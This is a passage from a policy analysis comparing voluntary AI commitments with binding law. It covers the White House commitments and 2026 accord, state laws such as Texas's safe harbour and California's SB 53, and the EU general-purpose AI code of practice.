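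The companies did much worse on protecting model weights. Wang and colleagues put the average at 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results. Giving Palantir zero in one calculation and full marks in the other would produce this difference. Either figure makes it the companies' weakest area. They averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information about risks with the government.

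All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which the researchers attributed to market forces. Companies have a commercial reason to tell customers what their products can do, even without a commitment to the White House.

A zero in this study means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which does not prove that the company broke its promise. A company might guard its model weights carefully and, for good reason, say little about how. Except for the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish proof. The study also has no comparison with what they would have done without the commitments, so a high score does not show that signing changed anything.

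More than a year after most of the companies signed, outsiders could not tell whether they had kept their commitments, which is still a serious problem for the Center's argument. The vague wording made this worse. Companies promised, for example, to work on "protecting children", and Wang and colleagues had to decide for themselves what would count. They recommended precise promises suited to each company's business, with a public progress report after a set period, such as six months. A separate set of White House commitments in 2024, on sexual images made without consent, gave different companies different duties. This is some evidence that soft law can improve with practice, though nobody added a reporting duty to the 2023 commitments.

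### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 the White House published voluntary commitments called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, list the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the terms in part as "police yourselves".

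The accord had no dates at first. The White House published some on 3 December, about nine weeks later, after its AI task force had met the companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out what each company agreed to do:

- By 31 December 2026, form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
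- By 31 January 2027, have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

This is a clear improvement on 2023, because anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. However, the pledges remain voluntary, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. There is also no deadline for publishing their findings. Companies are due to hire auditors a month before they must have minimum standards, so an auditor who starts promptly may have little to audit against. Castro and New warned of much the same problem in 2019.

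Neither the Center nor ITIF appears to have commented on the accord, which is voluntary, as Omaar wanted in 2024, but also puts money into auditors, which she did not want. The closest statement came on 3 September, before the accord, when ITIF (2026) responded to a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. Castro, by then ITIF's president, called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake", but accepted that advanced AI raises real questions for policymakers.

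### Speed and enforcement

Speed has some value because a law protects nobody while a legislature is still debating it, although writing a rule quickly does not make anyone follow it. Suppose ten companies can agree on a commitment in two months and five of them keep it, while a law takes three years and nine of them obey it. After five years, the commitment has produced 290 company-months of compliance (five companies for 58 months) and the law has produced 216 (nine companies for 24 months). The law's total overtakes the commitment's after about six and a half years.

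The government could also start with the commitment and replace it with the law after three years. The total after five years would then be 386, better than with either alone. In 2023, the Biden administration said it planned roughly this sequence. Speed is therefore a good reason to adopt commitments early, but a poor argument against passing a law later.

To argue against a law on the grounds that voluntary commitments adapt faster, Castro would need to show that the law does harm. He argues elsewhere that badly written rules delay useful products and take money away from other work, and a law that took three years to write may well be out of date when it passes. How much this matters depends on the law, and a legislature can reduce the problem by letting an agency update the details.

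The assumption that five companies keep the commitment may also be too generous if they know no law is coming. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was considering making the 2026 accord binding. As long as that remains possible, the six companies have a stronger reason to keep their word than the advertisers had in 2003.

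## Which binding rules the Center accepts, and voluntary standards written into law

The Center accepts some binding rules. In the February 2023 report where he called soft law often superior, Castro also set out ten principles for governments that decide they need regulation. Four bear on voluntary standards: regulate performance, not process; regulate sectors, not technologies; enforce existing rules; and seek expertise. The other six are mostly about costs and equal treatment. For instance, Castro wanted legislators to hold an AI system to the same standard as a person doing the same job, and to define AI narrowly enough to exclude spreadsheets.

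### Two rules for a lender

A process rule prescribes the steps a firm must take, while a performance-based rule sets the result and leaves the method to the firm. In Castro's credit-scoring example, a process rule might require lenders to train their models on diverse data. He preferred a performance-based rule requiring them to validate that their models assess risk accurately for every group that discrimination law protects.

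The lender in the earlier example turns down anyone whose predicted risk of default is 8% or more. Under the process rule, it buys records that cover more of an under-represented group and retrains its model, and an inspector confirms that the data are diverse. If the model then gives borrowers in that group an average risk of 6% but only 3% of them default, the lender has obeyed the process rule but would fail the performance-based one. It is probably refusing other people in the group who would have repaid.

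Under the performance-based rule, the lender can choose its own remedy, such as counting rent payments as well as past loans. A rule about diverse data would not have prompted that change. Castro added that shared measures of performance let buyers and regulators compare systems, and that firms can treat process rules as a checklist.

He is persuasive on this, but performance is harder to check than his example suggests. Suppose a small group has 50 borrowers and the model correctly gives each a 4% risk of default. There is still about one chance in seven that four or more will default, which is at least double the predicted rate and would make an accurate model look bad. So the regulator has to decide how many borrowers are enough and how big a gap counts as failure. The lender also has to know who belongs to which group and wait for some loans to go unpaid. A performance-based rule therefore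 depends on a technical standard, which supports the Center's 2019 letter.

### Sectors, existing law and NIST's face recognition tests

Castro compared AI to a knife, which safety regulators treat differently in a hospital, a restaurant kitchen and a factory. He wanted regulators who know the industry to write narrow rules for particular uses of AI. He suggested that insurance regulators may already have dealt with credit-scoring models that nobody can interpret, in which case it hardly matters whether an insurer's model uses machine learning. A law that made every sector follow the AI RMF would be close to the general AI rule that Castro opposed.

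Castro also pointed out that many laws apply whether or not a firm uses AI, including those on worker safety, product liability and discrimination, so a lender using AI would still have to follow fair lending law. He said regulators should explain how they will enforce these laws on AI, give guidance to firms and ask the public about possible gaps. He thought this often made new AI rules unnecessary.

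One of the two main proposals under his principle on expertise was the regulatory sandbox, in which a business gets a temporary exemption from specific rules and in return gives the regulator detailed information about its operations. In March 2026 Omaar presented Utah's use of sandboxes for AI in healthcare as a model for other states, according to ITIF's *Publications*.

The other was independent technical review, and Castro's example was NIST's testing of facial recognition. A facial recognition program can wrongly match two different people, or fail to match two photographs of the same person. NIST runs developers' programs on large sets of photographs and publishes how often each program makes each error. An airport can use the figures to choose a program, and a regulator could write a maximum error rate into a rule. Castro chose these tests even though NIST had released the AI RMF 13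 days before his report came out. Unlike the AI RMF, the tests produce the kind of number that a performance-based rule needs.

### State laws that use voluntary frameworks

Several states have nevertheless given voluntary frameworks some legal effect. A statute can impose a duty to follow or consider one, or offer a safe harbour, which protects a firm from some liability if it follows a named standard or framework. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* compares the main examples. Besides the AI RMF, these laws usually cite ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. The table shows where the laws stood in December 2026. The start dates for California and New York come from two compliance guides, Captain Compliance and AI Law Tracker.

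| Law | How it uses outside frameworks | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado AI Act (2024) | A duty for firms that use high-risk AI to run a risk programme in line with the AI RMF, ISO 42001 or similar, plus a defence for following one | Never took effect |
| Texas Responsible AI Governance Act | A defence for firms that find their own violations by internal review while following a recognised framework | In force since 1 January 2026 |
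| California SB 53 | A duty for large developers to publish how they approach national and international standards | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | A duty for developers to disclose how they handle outside standards | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Montana SB 212 | A duty for firms using AI in critical infrastructure to have a risk framework that considers outside standards | Enacted |

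Colorado went furthest in writing voluntary standards into law, but then repealed its act. Governor Jared Polis signed the repeal on 14 May 2026, about six weeks before the act was due to start (Morrison Foerster, 2026). According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026), the legislature adopted a working group's proposal almost word for word, and Fryc notes that the group had removed the references to outside standards. The new law concentrates on transparency, documentation and consumer rights when an automated tool materially influences an important decision, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). A lawsuit by xAI could have delayed the new law, but on 20 November Zweifel-Keegan still expected it to start on 1 January 2027 (*A view from DC*, 2026).

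That leaves Texas with the clearest safe harbour in force, but it is narrower than Fryc's summary suggests. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) bans a short list of practices, such as deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Only the attorney general can bring a case under it, and a firm has 60 days after a warning to fix the violation. Violations that cannot be fixed carry penalties of $80,000 to $200,000.

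A firm escapes liability if it discovers the violation through an internal review process and substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework, which would presumably include the AI RMF itself. A firm that discovers the violation through testing or someone else's feedback also escapes liability, even if it follows no framework. The clause does not protect a firm that follows NIST's guidance but fails to discover the violation.

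Texas courts will have to decide what substantial compliance means when NIST offers a catalogue and lets each organisation choose from it. Since the statute refers to the most recent version, NIST could change the conditions of a Texas defence without a vote in the Texas legislature. NIST's revisions to its voluntary guidance would then matter much more to companies, giving them more reason to lobby over those changes.

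Fryc writes that even without a statute, courts are using frameworks like the AI RMF to judge whether a company took reasonable care. However, the cases he cites for the general use of industry standards involved a school district in 2000 and a cruise line in 2012, long before the framework existed. He also lists cases in which following industry standards did not protect a manufacturer from punitive damages, for example because it knew of a remaining danger and failed to warn people.

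### What a safe harbour rewards

The AI RMF mostly describes how an organisation manages risk, so a law that gives credit for following it rewards process. This is in tension with Castro's second principle, even though the framework is the kind of voluntary guidance the Center likes.

A state could require accurate credit scoring for every group but excuse any lender that follows the AI RMF. A lender with almost no documentation might have a model that is accurate for everybody, while one that documents everything might still use a model that doubles the apparent risk of one group. The second lender would violate Castro's performance-based rule, but the safe harbour would excuse it. The Texas clause has a similar weakness, because its wording does not require a firm to fix the violation it found. Utah's defence for suppliers of mental health chatbots, described in Future of Privacy Forum's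 *Enacted AI Legislation Chart* (2026), also depends on proper documentation and a detailed policy on safeguards, neither of which shows that a chatbot is safe for a patient.

There is still a decent case for rewarding process. A lender that follows the AI RMF tests its model repeatedly, so it is more likely to find the error. Performance-based rules also work best for harms that happen often enough to measure. Lenders make thousands of loans, so a regulator can compare predictions with results every year. But if a model might help somebody build a biological weapon, a regulator cannot wait for the results, and the developer's precautions are much of what the regulator can inspect in advance.

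California reached a compromise in SB 813, a law on private organisations that audit AI systems. The bill first proposed in 2025 would have given certified developers a defence against claims for injury or property damage unless they caused the harm through intentional misconduct, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 has no such defence. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) leaves audits voluntary and makes a completed audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. A developer can therefore use an audit as evidence that it followed a good process, but the injured person can still rely on the harm that resulted.

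The state has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria for these auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that OpenAI supported the law. BSA opposed it because California would build its own system of audits and standards while national and international standards were still developing.

### SB 53 and the dispute over state rules

The Center makes the same complaint as BSA about state AI laws in general. California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. These developers must report a catastrophic safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it endangers lives. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish safety frameworks that include their approach to outside standards. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

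Omaar (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Gets More Wrong Than Right*, called incident reporting vital because regulators can learn from real failures, and praised the law's protection for whistleblowers. She also preferred letting firms publish their own safety frameworks to the annual outside audits in the vetoed SB 1047. These are largely process rules, and she accepted that the law should compel them. On substance, she argued that the revenue threshold penalises firms for their size and that the computing threshold misses smaller but capable models.

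Her main objection was that a state had passed the law. She thought the same provisions could have been a net improvement in a federal law. She expected other states to imitate California without copying it exactly, so companies would spend money complying with overlapping rules. She also argued that a state cannot control how people elsewhere misuse a model, and that California's law would make Republicans in Congress less willing to compromise.

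By contrast, Brookings, another Washington think tank, expects SB 53 to act as a national standard, because most major AI developers operate in California and are unlikely to keep different safety practices for different states. Omaar answered that a company must still obey the rules of every state where it does business, wherever its headquarters are.

New York passed a similar law with small differences, which gives Omaar's argument some support. In January 2026 she criticised those differences for adding costs without improving safety. But the two states require nearly the same disclosure about outside standards, and one document could probably satisfy both. Omaar's 2025 article does not estimate the cost of the duplication, and its claim that state action harms innovation "by definition" assumes the point in dispute.

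On 12 December 2025 the Center welcomed President Trump's executive order against fragmented state AI laws. In *The White House AI Order Sends the Right Message*, Castro (2025) called federal preemption, where federal law overrides state law, "essential". The order could not override state laws by itself and relied on federal agencies and funding conditions. Alston & Bird's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Aiming to Curb State AI Regulation* (2025) advised businesses to keep obeying state law. Castro accepted that executive action could not settle the matter and wanted Congress to legislate.

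According to Arroyo's summary in the legal publication Lawfare, the order also directed officials to draft a proposal for Congress that would leave states free to act on child safety, data centre infrastructure and their own procurement. Castro thought such exceptions were sensible. The Consumer Federation of America took the opposing view in its *CFA Statement on Trump's Executive Order on State AI Regulation* (2025), calling attempts to stop states regulating AI "unpopular, undemocratic, and dangerous".

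If Congress overrode California's SB 53 and passed nothing similar, developers would no longer be bound by its duty to report incidents, which Omaar considered vital. She wanted a federal law to keep the good parts of the Californian one. In his statement, Castro asked for regulation that was "targeted and minimally invasive", but he did not name any duties that a federal law should contain.

### The European code of practice

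The EU has tied a voluntary code to a binding law more tightly than any American state has. The AI Act imposes duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. Providers can follow the code to help meet those duties, and the Commission has confirmed that it is adequate for this purpose (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025).

The Center commented in September 2024, before there was a draft of the code. Bhatti (2024) summarised its six recommendations in *Comments to the European AI Office on Trustworthy General-Purpose AI Models*. The full submission (Center for Data Innovation, 2024) did not object to the code's link with the AI Act, though the Act had already passed and the consultation was about what the code should contain. The submission asked for a flexible, "outcome-driven" approach and, on copyright, for best practices instead of mandated technologies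 or processes. This is close to Castro's second principle.

The Center also wanted the code to focus on risks already observed and to start with obligations that companies could already meet. The European AI Office, which supervises these models, would then add to the code in stages. Companies would not have to commit to things they could not do, but the first version would change little, and a code confined mainly to observed risks would give less attention to rare disasters that had not happened yet.

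CAIDP, a group that campaigns on AI policy, thought the second draft of the code was already too lenient. It counted 30 uses of phrases like "are encouraged" and asked for firm requirements, public risk assessments and independent evaluation. IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act's Provisions* (2025) reported that CCIA, the computer and communications trade association, still considered the final code of July 2025 a disproportionate burden.

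### Do voluntary standards need a legal incentive?

In *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice*, Google worried that the Act and the code would slow AI in Europe, but it signed anyway. Google's duties as a provider under the Act would have applied whether or not it signed, and the AI Office was due to start enforcing them for new models in August 2026. A legal incentive can evidently persuade a firm with serious doubts about a code to sign it, though Google's signature does not show that its models became safer.

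Fryc makes the broader case for such incentives. A company that can show it follows a recognised framework has a better defence in court, and regulators are more likely to treat it in good faith, so it has a reason to adopt one before any law requires it. This addresses the weakness of the 2023 White House commitments, which gave companies no legal reward for keeping them. Fryc also thinks following the frameworks is good management, though companies that agree would not need a safe harbour to persuade them to adopt one.

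The Center does not appear to have answered this argument directly or taken a position on safe harbours for following the AI RMF. It came closest in its European comments, where it argued that limiting legal obligations to what is necessary leaves businesses room to exceed them voluntarily. This explains why a responsible company might do more than the law requires, but not why a reluctant company would.

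Castro's objection to process rules suggests a better reply, which is that a legislature could protect only lenders that follow the framework and keep the gap between predicted and actual defaults within a set margin for every group. Lenders would then have a legal reason to use the AI RMF, but they could not use good paperwork to excuse a bad model.
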